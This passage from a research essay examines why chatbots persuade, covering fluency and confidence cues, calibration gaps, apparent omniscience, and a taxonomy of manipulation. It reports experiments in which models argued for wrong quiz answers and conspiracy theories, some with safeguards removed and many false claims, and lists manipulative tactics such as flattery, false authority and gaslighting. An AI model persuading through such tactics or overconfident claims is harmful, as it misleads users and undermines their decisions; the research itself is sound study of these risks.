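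The position the model argued seems to explain more. When it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it introduced evidence in 98% of conversations and engaged with the user's own reasoning in 84.8%. When it argued the opposite, those figures fell to 88% and 51.8%, and it hedged and changed the subject more often. People rated it about equally persuasive in both cases, although it moved opinions much less in the second. The difference in evidence might be specific to this topic, since one position may have better-known arguments.

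Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) give another reason to distrust such ratings in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. They had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money, with a version of GPT-5 that played either an extrovert or an introvert and argued for or against. People rated the model as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Whether its personality matched theirs made little difference, and introverts trusted the introverted version less.

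People rated a chatbot most persuasive when it told them what they already thought. They also saw it as warmer and more competent, which suggests that ratings of a chatbot's character depend heavily on whether people agree with it. Researchers who measured only these ratings could easily mistake agreement for influence.

### Can a chatbot seem both friendly and impartial?

People see machines as impartial partly because machines have no feelings about the issue, and a chatbot that expresses feelings could spoil that impression. But it matters what the feelings are about. "I'm sorry your rent is going up" shows concern for the user and leaves open whether a rent cap would help, while "I worry about what rent caps do to families looking for a home" takes a side. A chatbot might be able to be kind to the user and still be fair about the evidence, as a good librarian can.

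A chatbot may seem friendly partly because it is a machine. It can seem patient and accepting because nobody is there to judge, and Boissin and colleagues suggested that this may make it easier for people to admit doubt.

People might also treat a chatbot as a person at one moment and a machine at the next. If Eun-Ju Lee is right that the machine heuristic operates only when people are thinking about the source, a reader could warm to Alex out of habit during the conversation, then think "it's only a machine, so it has no reason to mislead me" when deciding whether to believe its answer. Both reactions would add to the chatbot's influence without the reader noticing that they conflict.

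The experiments give this idea limited support. In Kadambi and colleagues' study, warmth increased trust by about as much in competent versions as in incompetent ones, so friendliness did not undermine trust in a capable machine. But the topics were biology, American history, healthy living and relationships, on which people have little reason to suspect a chatbot of political bias. The researchers also asked about trust, not impartiality. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that trust in AI is "not one thing" and includes judgements of both morality and performance. Friendliness could make a chatbot seem both kinder and less neutral, and answers to a single question about trust might then show no change.

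A better experiment would give everyone the same argument on a contested issue like rent control. Some readers would see it with a name and a friendly opening, and others would see it plain. The researchers would tell half of each group that a chatbot wrote it and the other half that a person did. Each reader would rate both how much the writer seemed to care about them and how impartial the writer seemed. If different readers gave the two ratings, high averages on both wouldn't show that anyone saw the writer as both caring and impartial. The researchers would also measure readers' opinions on the issue before and after they read the argument.

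If a chatbot can benefit from seeming both caring and impartial, readers should rate the friendly chatbot about as impartial as the plain one and more impartial than the friendly person. The friendly chatbot should also change more minds than either. If friendliness makes a chatbot seem less neutral, readers should rate the friendly chatbot as more caring but less impartial than the plain one, and it might be no more persuasive.

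Adding a warning about the chatbot's motives would help show how much the friendly version still relied on seeming neutral. If its friendliness had already made readers suspicious, the warning should reduce its influence less than the plain version's. But a smaller reduction could also mean that people forgive a motive in a speaker they like, so the researchers would need the impartiality ratings to distinguish the two explanations.

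## Why do fluency and confidence mislead when a machine writes?

A chatbot with no name, voice or friendly manner still writes well and usually sounds confident. GPT-3's answer about the moon showed that a language model can sound just as confident when it is wrong. But readers used to human writers may take its fluency and confidence as signs of knowledge.

### What a person's prose reveals

Processing fluency is the ease with which someone reads and understands a text. People tend to take that ease as a sign of truth, even when it has nothing to do with the content. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read.

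The confidence heuristic is a similar rule of thumb, by which people assume that someone who sounds sure probably knows. It works reasonably well because people who expect to lose credibility if they are confidently wrong have a reason to sound sure only when they are. In a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues, mock jurors found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one, but they found the hesitant witness more credible after learning that both had made a mistake.

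Fluent writing is informative too, since people usually write better about subjects they know.

### A worked example

Suppose that 90% of experts and 30% of novices write fluently. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A reader who knows nothing else about the author of the rent-control paragraph thinks there is a 50% chance that an expert wrote it. Out of 100 experts and 100 novices, 90 experts and 30 novices would write fluently, so the chance that a fluent author is an expert is:

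> 90 ÷ (90 + 30) = 75%

Fluency has raised the reader's guess by 25 points. Clumsy prose would have been informative too, lowering the guess to 12.5% (10 ÷ 80).

Now suppose that a language model wrote the paragraph, and the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that its claims are right. The model writes fluently 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Out of 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, 90 of each will be fluent:

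> 90 ÷ (90 + 90) = 50%

The reader has learned nothing from the fluency and should stay at 50%. A reader who applies the rule that works for people will end up at 75%.

The mistake is smaller when the model is more accurate. If 95% of its answers are right, the same rule raises the guess from 95% to about 98%, so the habit does less harm on average. But fluency still doesn't help readers find the 5% of answers that are wrong, and those who have stopped checking will miss more of them.

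### Con artists and columnists

Con artists were fluent long before language models existed, and a newspaper columnist may write as confidently about vaccines as about housing. If readers have coped with them, worrying about chatbots may seem odd.

The worry depends on how closely fluency tracks knowledge, not on whether fluent ignorance is new. Suppose that con artists and other bluffers raise the share of novices who write fluently from 30% to 60%. Fluency would then raise the reader's guess that a writer is knowledgeable from 50% to 60% (90 ÷ 150), instead of 75%. It would still carry some information because many novices can't write fluently, but it carries none when right and wrong answers read equally well.

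The columnist is a harder case, because his prose may be as polished on subjects he doesn't understand as on those he does. A reader who knows this shouldn't treat his fluency as evidence of understanding either. The same is true of any writer who is equally fluent whether or not they know the subject. Such writers used to be unusual, but now anyone with a question can ask a chatbot, which writes this way.

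### The calibration gap

Whether real models fit the example depends on how much their prose reveals about their errors. A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, and researchers can use these as its internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Users don't normally see this estimate. The calibration gap is the difference between the model's estimate and the users' own.

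Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the accuracy of language models with how accurate 301 Americans thought they were. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people each read the models' ordinary explanations for 40 answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

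People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, the models' internal estimates favoured the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, while people's estimates did so only 59% to 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. People's small advantage over guessing came either from hints in the explanations about which answers were wrong or from their own knowledge. Much of the information in the models' internal estimates did not reach them.

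In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and stated certainty. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median length of 115 words, and the short ones 34. Some people saw only a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read superficially and used length as a cue.

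Length misleads for the same reason as processing fluency, even though a longer text takes more effort to read. A person who knows little about a subject soon runs out of things to say, while a model can produce another paragraph with little computation. Longer text isn't always more persuasive, though. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, the AI did no worse when they told it to be brief.

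The overestimates in this study are probably larger than those in everyday use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Few participants knew enough to correct the models' answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer, they were right only 33% of the time.

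### Explanations for wrong answers

Newer experiments have found that an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

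People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than without one, but their judgements were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. A more persuasive style did not increase reliance further, perhaps because the exaggerated wording in the extreme version put people on guard.

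*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* also found, in an experiment with 308 people, that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies or when the answers came with sources. A reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, and a source gives them something to check. But sources can also mislead. A review of earlier research in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they give an answer little support.

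These experiments varied explanations, length or stated certainty. A direct test of fluency would show people the same machine-written answer in smooth and clumsy versions, then do the same with an answer they believed a person had written. If readers understood that fluency is a weaker sign of accuracy when a machine writes, clumsy wording should reduce their trust in the machine's answer less than in the person's.

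### Does it help if a chatbot admits doubt?

If a chatbot said when it was unsure, its wording could become informative again. People do respond to such statements. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people decided whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up. Nearly 90% relied on answers that expressed strong certainty, and about 90% looked up answers that expressed doubt. Nearly 90% also relied on plain statements such as "The answer is (A)". A chatbot can therefore benefit from the confidence heuristic without claiming certainty, just by leaving out doubt, as the rent-control paragraph does when it states that developers build less.

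Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether people make better decisions when an AI expresses doubt. They had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, most with help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In one group, half the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, the doubt was impersonal, as in "There is uncertainty, but it seems". People who saw the first-person version agreed with the AI less and got more questions right than people whose AI expressed no doubt. The impersonal version had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

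The improvement is surprising because Kim and colleagues added hedges to right and wrong answers alike, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check other sources, which the study allowed. Doubting an AI that is wrong half the time is usually worthwhile. If the AI were right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly cast doubt on correct answers and might make decisions worse.

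A more detailed display of uncertainty may not help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw either a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or highlighting that showed the model's uncertainty about each word.

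None of the displays made people more accurate. Word-by-word highlighting raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and scores for each step made people less likely to open the links for checking the answer (31.8% against 55.7%). People may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking, which would be risky because the scores came from the model and, as Villavicencio and colleagues point out, models' confidence estimates are often too high.

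When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the model's stated certainty matched its internal estimate, people were better at judging which answers to trust. Their own answers did not improve, because people who know that an answer is doubtful don't necessarily know a better one.

### How well do current models express doubt?

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* and concluded that language models still convey their uncertainty poorly. They say that models typically sound confident even when they would likely give a conflicting answer if asked again. Most of the studies they cite tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the newest models may do better. They also cite evidence that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, express their confidence more accurately than other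 models.

Training may be part of the cause. Developers adjust their models using people's ratings of answers, and Steyvers and colleagues note that people prefer detailed and generally longer explanations. They suggest that training on these preferences makes models more convincing than their knowledge justifies. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), summarizing earlier work, adds that people also prefer answers that sound certain. If so, readers' use of fluency and confidence as cues has helped produce models that are persuasive because of those cues, without anyone intending it.

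A model also can't reliably hedge only its wrong answers, because its internal estimates separate right from wrong imperfectly. Yona and colleagues find that results for realistic factual questions cluster between 70% and 85% on the measure that gave 75% to 78% in the calibration study. They simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and declines to answer when it is unsure. To cut its errors to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. They propose that models instead give uncertain answers and indicate how uncertain they are, which would keep the useful ones.

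A model that expressed its uncertainty perfectly would still confidently state false answers to which it assigned a high probability, which Yona and colleagues call "honest mistakes". These mistakes might even become more persuasive, because readers who had learned to trust the model's hedges would have good reason to believe an answer without one.

### Language models against paid persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared a confident model with people paid to persuade. In the first study, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted with either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person whose pay depended on steering them towards an assigned answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Quiz takers knew their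 partner could be a human or an AI, but weren't told which.

Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader was assigned to argue for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a person. The gap was small when that answer was right (88.6% against 85.1%) and larger when it was wrong (45.7% against 35.4%). People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, compared with 62.4% for those a human tried to mislead and 55.1% for those Claude tried to mislead.

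A second study compared the model DeepSeek v3 with the human persuaders from the first. DeepSeek was not significantly more persuasive overall, but it was better at misleading people (34.7% against 28.2%). This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models did better because they expressed more conviction. They estimated how much of Claude's advantage came from particular features of its language. The clearest result was for "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", which Claude used more than people did. These accounted for about 1.4 points of its 7.9-point advantage, or 18%. Claude also wrote more, averaging about 70 words per chat against 14 for the human persuaders. Length accounted for an estimated 4.8 points, but this estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be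 zero.

This modestly supports the confidence heuristic. Claude also hedged less than people did, but hedging did not predict whether quiz takers went along with a persuader. DeepSeek used maximizers even more than Claude but was less persuasive overall. The researchers did not randomly assign the wording, so maximizers may have accompanied something else that persuaded people, such as better arguments.

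Standard formulas put Claude's messages in the study at about an eighth-grade reading level and the humans' between third and fourth grade. Both are easy for most adults, but if ease of reading alone were persuasive, the humans should have had the advantage. People may have followed Claude because they took its longer words and fuller sentences as signs of expertise.

The study also suggests that a machine can lose influence when it makes confident errors. Claude's advantage began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, mainly because people became less willing to follow it when it argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The rate fell similarly for DeepSeek but barely changed for the human persuaders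 (60.0% and 59.1%).

Quiz takers did not know for certain who their partner was, so they may have been penalizing the confident style more than the machine, much as the mock jurors penalized the confident witness. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that readers can correct for misplaced confidence once they notice it.

People have to catch an error before it lowers their trust in the chatbot, and these quiz takers already had a good idea of the right answer. Someone who can't tell that a vacancy rate is false has no reason to trust the chatbot's next answer any less. The loss of trust also stays within one conversation unless the error becomes public. Kim and colleagues recall a lawyer who submitted fake judicial opinions written by ChatGPT to a court in 2023. A case like that can make people warier of chatbots in general, but the next false answer will still read like a true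 one.

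## Does seeming to know everything make a chatbot persuasive?

A chatbot can answer a question about rents, antibiotics or the moon landing in detail within seconds. This range can persuade people in two ways. First, its real breadth means the system can probably produce relevant evidence whatever objection someone raises. Second, its apparent omniscience, the impression that it knows every subject, may lead people to accept a claim just because the system made it.

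Suppose a reader of the rent-control paragraph objects that her city exempts new buildings. If the chatbot replies with figures on construction in cities with similar exemptions, and the figures change her mind, it has persuaded her by argument. But she might drop her objection even without figures, because she assumes that a system that has read everything must have considered it already. In that case she has deferred to the chatbot.

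A long, detailed answer both contains arguments and makes a chatbot seem to know everything, so in practice it is hard to tell which of these persuades people.

### The supply of facts

There is strong evidence that actual breadth of knowledge makes a chatbot persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers randomly assigned the models different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or concentrating on facts and evidence. Concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.34 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than that basic instruction.

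Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasion between all experimental conditions. However, the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, so messages with more claims may also have persuaded people for some other reason.

A conversation with GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. This is consistent with broad knowledge helping a system answer each person's objections, but a nine-minute conversation also contains more material of every kind.

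The extra facts were often less accurate. Overall, fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on information and 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average condition had 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

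The inaccuracy did not itself make the models more persuasive, so it seems to be a by-product of producing so many claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it was no more persuasive than when they gave it the ordinary instruction to use facts. This is a weak test, because telling the model to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, inaccurate claims also did not predict greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

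### Language models against champion debaters

If facts are so effective, people who are good at using them should be able to compete. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared several AI models with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. The debaters and the models then tried to persuade members of the public in text conversations. The researchers did not tell the public who was human.

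The AI models moved opinions by about 6.0 points more than the debaters did. In a second study, 43 of the debaters returned after using a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. The AI's lead was then 4.1 points, but the debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write at roughly their length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. Under the constraint, the difference in persuasion was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

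Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it can deliver, and the number of claims does predict persuasion very well across their conditions. But the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation, judging by the reported increase after coaching, and still matched an AI that made 12, so the number of claims can't be all that matters.

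The constraint may also have made people less ready to defer to the AI, as well as giving them fewer facts to consider. An instant 300-word answer can make a system seem to know everything, and people found the slower AI more human-like. The experiment shows that speed and length matter, but not whether they matter because the AI gave more information or because it seemed to know everything.

People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

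One result counts slightly against deference. Psychologists generally expect opinions to fade faster when people have adopted them without much thought, but the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. Both remaining effects were so small that the comparison is only weak evidence of how people had formed their opinions.

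*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), an earlier summary of the research, found no average advantage for AI. Across seven studies with 17,422 participants, the average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans was only 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Individual results varied a lot, with some favouring AI and others favouring humans.

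The two findings are compatible. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025, so the newest model they covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and several results came from GPT-3. More than half of the comparisons also used a single written message. In that format, nobody can raise an objection for the model to answer with its broad knowledge, and a human writer with enough time can include as many facts as a model can. Single messages did worse than conversations in an analysis that accounted for the model and the subject, but it included only 12 results, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

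### Can abundant claims promote a falsehood?

A chatbot's real breadth of knowledge would be less worrying if it mainly helped people argue for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. The results below are from the first three studies, which used versions of GPT-4o and measured belief on a 100-point scale.

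| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Instructed to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two studies, the model was about as good at spreading belief in the theories as at reducing it. The truth still had some advantage, because very large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against a theory. With the safeguards removed, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points away from their theory, and only 7% moved that far towards it.

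Requiring accurate arguments cut the model's power to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds. Part of the drop occurred because the model sometimes failed to argue for the theory and talked people out of it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect. A system that knows many true facts about an event can choose the suggestive ones and leave out the context, as the rent-control paragraph does on a small scale when it omits exemptions for new buildings. Checking each claim separately would not reveal that context was missing.

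A fourth study tested four newer models. Three again moved beliefs substantially in both directions, but GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. So a model with broad enough knowledge to support a falsehood won't necessarily do so.

After an AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. In the first study, belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. If people had simply been deferring to AI, learning that one had just deceived them should have made them reluctant to believe another. They seem to have responded to the corrections themselves, or to the researchers' admission that the earlier claims were false.

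### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

The best way to test for deference is to remove the arguments, or to show people that the system doesn't deserve their trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did both in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In four experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. The first four discussions gave the adviser a track record. In the last one, the adviser always argued against the person's original answer.

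In the first experiment, 123 students talked with GPT-4.5 and learned the correct answer after each discussion. 95% of students adopted the model's answer to the last question when it had been right all four times before, and 61% did when it had been wrong all four times, even though students rated the always-wrong assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. Students had been very unsure about the last question, so about 40% would have switched by chance.

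In the second experiment, another 128 students did the same without learning the correct answers. The model's record then made no difference, as 90% followed the model that had always been right and 89% followed the one that had always been wrong.

The third experiment, with 420 students, came closest to separating deference to the chatbot from the effect of its arguments. Some students had a conversation as before, while others only saw a message from "The LLM Assistant" claiming that a particular answer was correct. The last question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always supported the wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched to that answer.

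| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with correct answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without them | 38% | 48% |
| Bare message, with correct answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| Bare message, without them | 19% | 16% |

Without the correct answers, the model that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of people and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

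Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of students and bare messages 17%. Only about 3% would have switched by chance. A message without any reasons therefore had a little over a third of the effect of a conversation:

> (17 − 3) ÷ (42 − 3) ≈ 36%

This suggests that some people defer to a machine's unexplained answer even when they are almost certain of their own. But the figure isn't a reliable estimate of how much deference contributes to persuasion in a conversation. The instructions called the bare message a hint from an "experimental" assistant, which doesn't suggest it knows everything. A long explanation could also increase deference by making the assistant look more knowledgeable, and some students may have changed their answers simply because something disagreed with them.

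Students' responses to true and false answers also suggest that the two processes differ. People who weigh an argument should accept a true answer more readily than a false one, while people who defer should accept both equally readily. Among students who never learned the correct answers, conversations in the first four rounds succeeded 81% of the time when the model argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. Bare messages did no better for true answers (25%) than for false ones (32%). So students who had a conversation did evaluate what the model wrote, at least on questions they felt confident about. On questions they were unsure about, true and false answers were about equally persuasive.

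In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, this time using adults recruited online. In the first disagreement, before either kind of adviser had a track record, 83% of people adopted GPT-5's answer and 50% adopted a human's. Trust in the model seemed to start high and fall only when people saw it make mistakes. Apparent omniscience would explain this, since people may already have an impression of what chatbots know. Better arguments would also explain it, because the human advisers often knew little about the questions. The researchers didn't tell participants who the adviser was, but 94% of those who had talked with GPT-5 recognised it as an AI afterwards. The few who thought it was human were, if anything, easier to persuade, but there were only nine of them.

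These results probably exaggerate how much people defer in everyday life. The researchers paid nothing for correct answers, and few people care much about a physics puzzle. But people who consult a chatbot outside a laboratory rarely learn the correct answer immediately, which was the only thing that made these students more careful.

### Does trust carry over from one subject to another?

A chatbot seems to know everything when users generalise from its good answers. Someone who has had good answers about cooking and computer problems may assume that the answer about rent control is just as good. This assumption is unreliable because a model can be excellent at well-documented subjects and poor at obscure ones.

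The experiments so far offer indirect evidence of such generalising. In the study by Jones and colleagues, when people learned the correct answers, a good record on four questions made them more willing to accept the assistant's answer to a fifth. The questions came from several subjects, but the researchers chose them by how confident people were rather than by subject, so the result doesn't show whether trust earned in physics extends to logic, let alone politics.

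A single conversation can also raise trust in AI generally. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, trust in generative AI rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale after a model argued against a conspiracy theory, and by 0.52 points after it argued for one. People could not tell during the conversation how accurate the model was, so they may have been responding to how much it seemed to know. The difference between the two groups was small, and in a later analysis of all four studies, trust rose more when the model argued against the theories.

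People who already trusted AI changed their minds more in either direction, which is consistent with deference to the chatbot. Frequent users of AI changed their minds less. They may have seen enough mistakes to stop thinking that a chatbot knows everything, but they also differ from other people in many other ways.

Doubt seems to carry over less easily. In the second and third experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who never learned the correct answers often rejected false claims on questions they felt sure about. Yet they were just as likely to follow the same assistant on the last question as students whose assistant had always been right. A housing economist who spots an error in the rent-control paragraph might correct it, then ask the chatbot about her medication without extra caution.

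Researchers could test this directly by having people question a chatbot about a subject they know well, with the chatbot giving some people good answers and others bad ones. The chatbot would then make the same claim to everyone about a subject they don't know. If people generalise from the first subject to the second, those who got good answers should believe the claim more.

### The illusion of consensus

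A chatbot that seems to know everything may also seem to be reporting common knowledge. For example, the sentence "A cap on rents makes letting less profitable, so developers build less" reads like an encyclopaedia entry. It has no named author, no "in my view" and no mention of anyone who disagrees. Readers associate this style with reference books, in which editors and specialists have usually checked that an entry reflects the state of the field. A chatbot can write in the same style without those checks. The illusion of consensus is the mistake of reading one model's output as the settled view of a field.

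The mistake is easy to make because the output is sometimes right about the consensus. Most academic economists doubt that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing. But they don't have the same professional authority on whether security for existing tenants is worth a smaller supply, because that depends on what people value. A paragraph that covers both questions in the same tone can make both look settled.

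Repetition can make a chatbot's answer seem better supported than it is. If three friends each ask the same chatbot about rent control and compare answers, they may think that three sources agree when they have consulted only one. Someone who asks the chatbot twice may make the same mistake.

This influence differs from ordinary deference to an expert because a reader who believes she has heard from the whole profession has no reason to ask what other economists think, as she might after reading one economist she trusts. Researchers could measure this illusion of consensus by showing people the paragraph as the work of either a chatbot or a named economist, then asking what share of economists would agree with each sentence. If the illusion exists, people who think a chatbot wrote the paragraph should give higher estimates, especially for sentences on which economists are divided.

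### When the number of claims persuades

A chatbot can also persuade through the sheer number of claims it makes, which is different from both deference and argument. Suppose it gives a reader twenty claims against rent control and she can't check any of them. Three claims would have moved her less, so she isn't just deferring to the chatbot's verdict. But she can't be judging the arguments on their merits either, because she can't tell which claims are true or how much each one matters.

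Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't rule this out. Each claim might add a little support, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Like length and fluency, the number of claims is less informative when a machine writes, because a model can quickly produce a long list for either side.

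Other evidence is mixed. In the *Just the Facts* experiments, an AI lost most of its influence when it could not use evidence, which suggests that seeming to know everything does little to persuade people by itself. In most of the label experiments, telling people that an AI was speaking also added little or no influence. But verdicts given without explanation changed some confident people's answers, and many people kept following an assistant after it had been wrong four times.

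An experiment to separate these influences would have everyone discuss rent control with the same chatbot, but would vary how much it seemed to know. Beforehand, some people would ask it about several unrelated subjects and get good answers. For others, it would decline those questions because it covered only housing. The researchers would also randomly give each person one of four replies about rent control:

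- a verdict with no reasons
- three strong claims
- the same three claims and seventeen weak ones, all true but barely relevant
- twenty strong claims

Housing economists would rate the strength of the claims in advance. The researchers would add neutral background to the shorter replies so that all four were equally long and arrived equally quickly. They would measure opinions before and after the replies.

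If people defer to the chatbot, its verdict alone should change more minds when it seems to know everything. If they weigh its arguments, twenty strong claims should persuade them more than three strong and seventeen weak ones. If they respond to the number of claims, three strong claims should persuade them more when the seventeen weak ones are added, even though economists think the weak ones add almost nothing. These influences could also combine, so that weak claims persuade readers only when the chatbot seems to know everything, because readers assume it would mention only claims that matter.

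A chatbot limited to housing might seem like a specialist, and participants in the study by Teigen and colleagues expected an AI with specialist training to be slightly more persuasive than an ordinary one. If the limited chatbot seemed more expert on housing, people might defer to it as readily as to the unrestricted one, and the researchers would miss the effect they were looking for. They would therefore have to ask people how much they thought the chatbot knew about housing as well as in general.

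## How do current taxonomies of manipulation treat these influences?

Researchers who want to know whether a chatbot manipulates people usually start with a list of tactics or features to look for. That list affects what they measure, and can affect what developers train a model to avoid and what an interface warns users about. If presumed neutrality or apparent omniscience isn't on the list, researchers may miss it even when it changes people's minds.

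### Google DeepMind's six mechanisms

El-Sayed and colleagues compiled their list by reviewing research from several fields and holding workshops with philosophers, linguists, neuroscientists and economists. They identified features that help a language model persuade people, grouped them into six mechanisms, and then ranked the mechanisms by risk of harm. They call the ranking "not an exact science".

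| Mechanism | Examples of model features | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Believable answers whatever the context, false authority, misrepresenting its identity | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Appeals to guilt and fear, gaslighting, scapegoating, threats | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | "I", names and job titles, simulated feelings | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, flattery, mimicry, agreeing with the user | Intermediate |
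| Alteration of the choice environment | Anchoring, defaults, framing, cherry-picking | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to their views or personality | Lower |

The ranking is about process harm, which comes from the way an AI persuades someone, such as frightening them out of thinking a decision through. Outcome harm comes from what the person then believes or does. If an AI gave someone honest reasons to eat more healthily and that person then developed an eating disorder, this would be outcome harm without process harm. Someone who buys insurance because an AI exaggerated the risk of burglary suffers process harm, even if the policy is good value.

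El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm partly because outcomes depend so much on the user. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is underweight. By contrast, they think a developer can tell without knowing the user that gaslighting, or making people doubt their sense of reality, undermines autonomy.

They count a model's output as manipulative if it meets three conditions:

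1. The model communicates it in a way likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It does this by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to undermine the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making.

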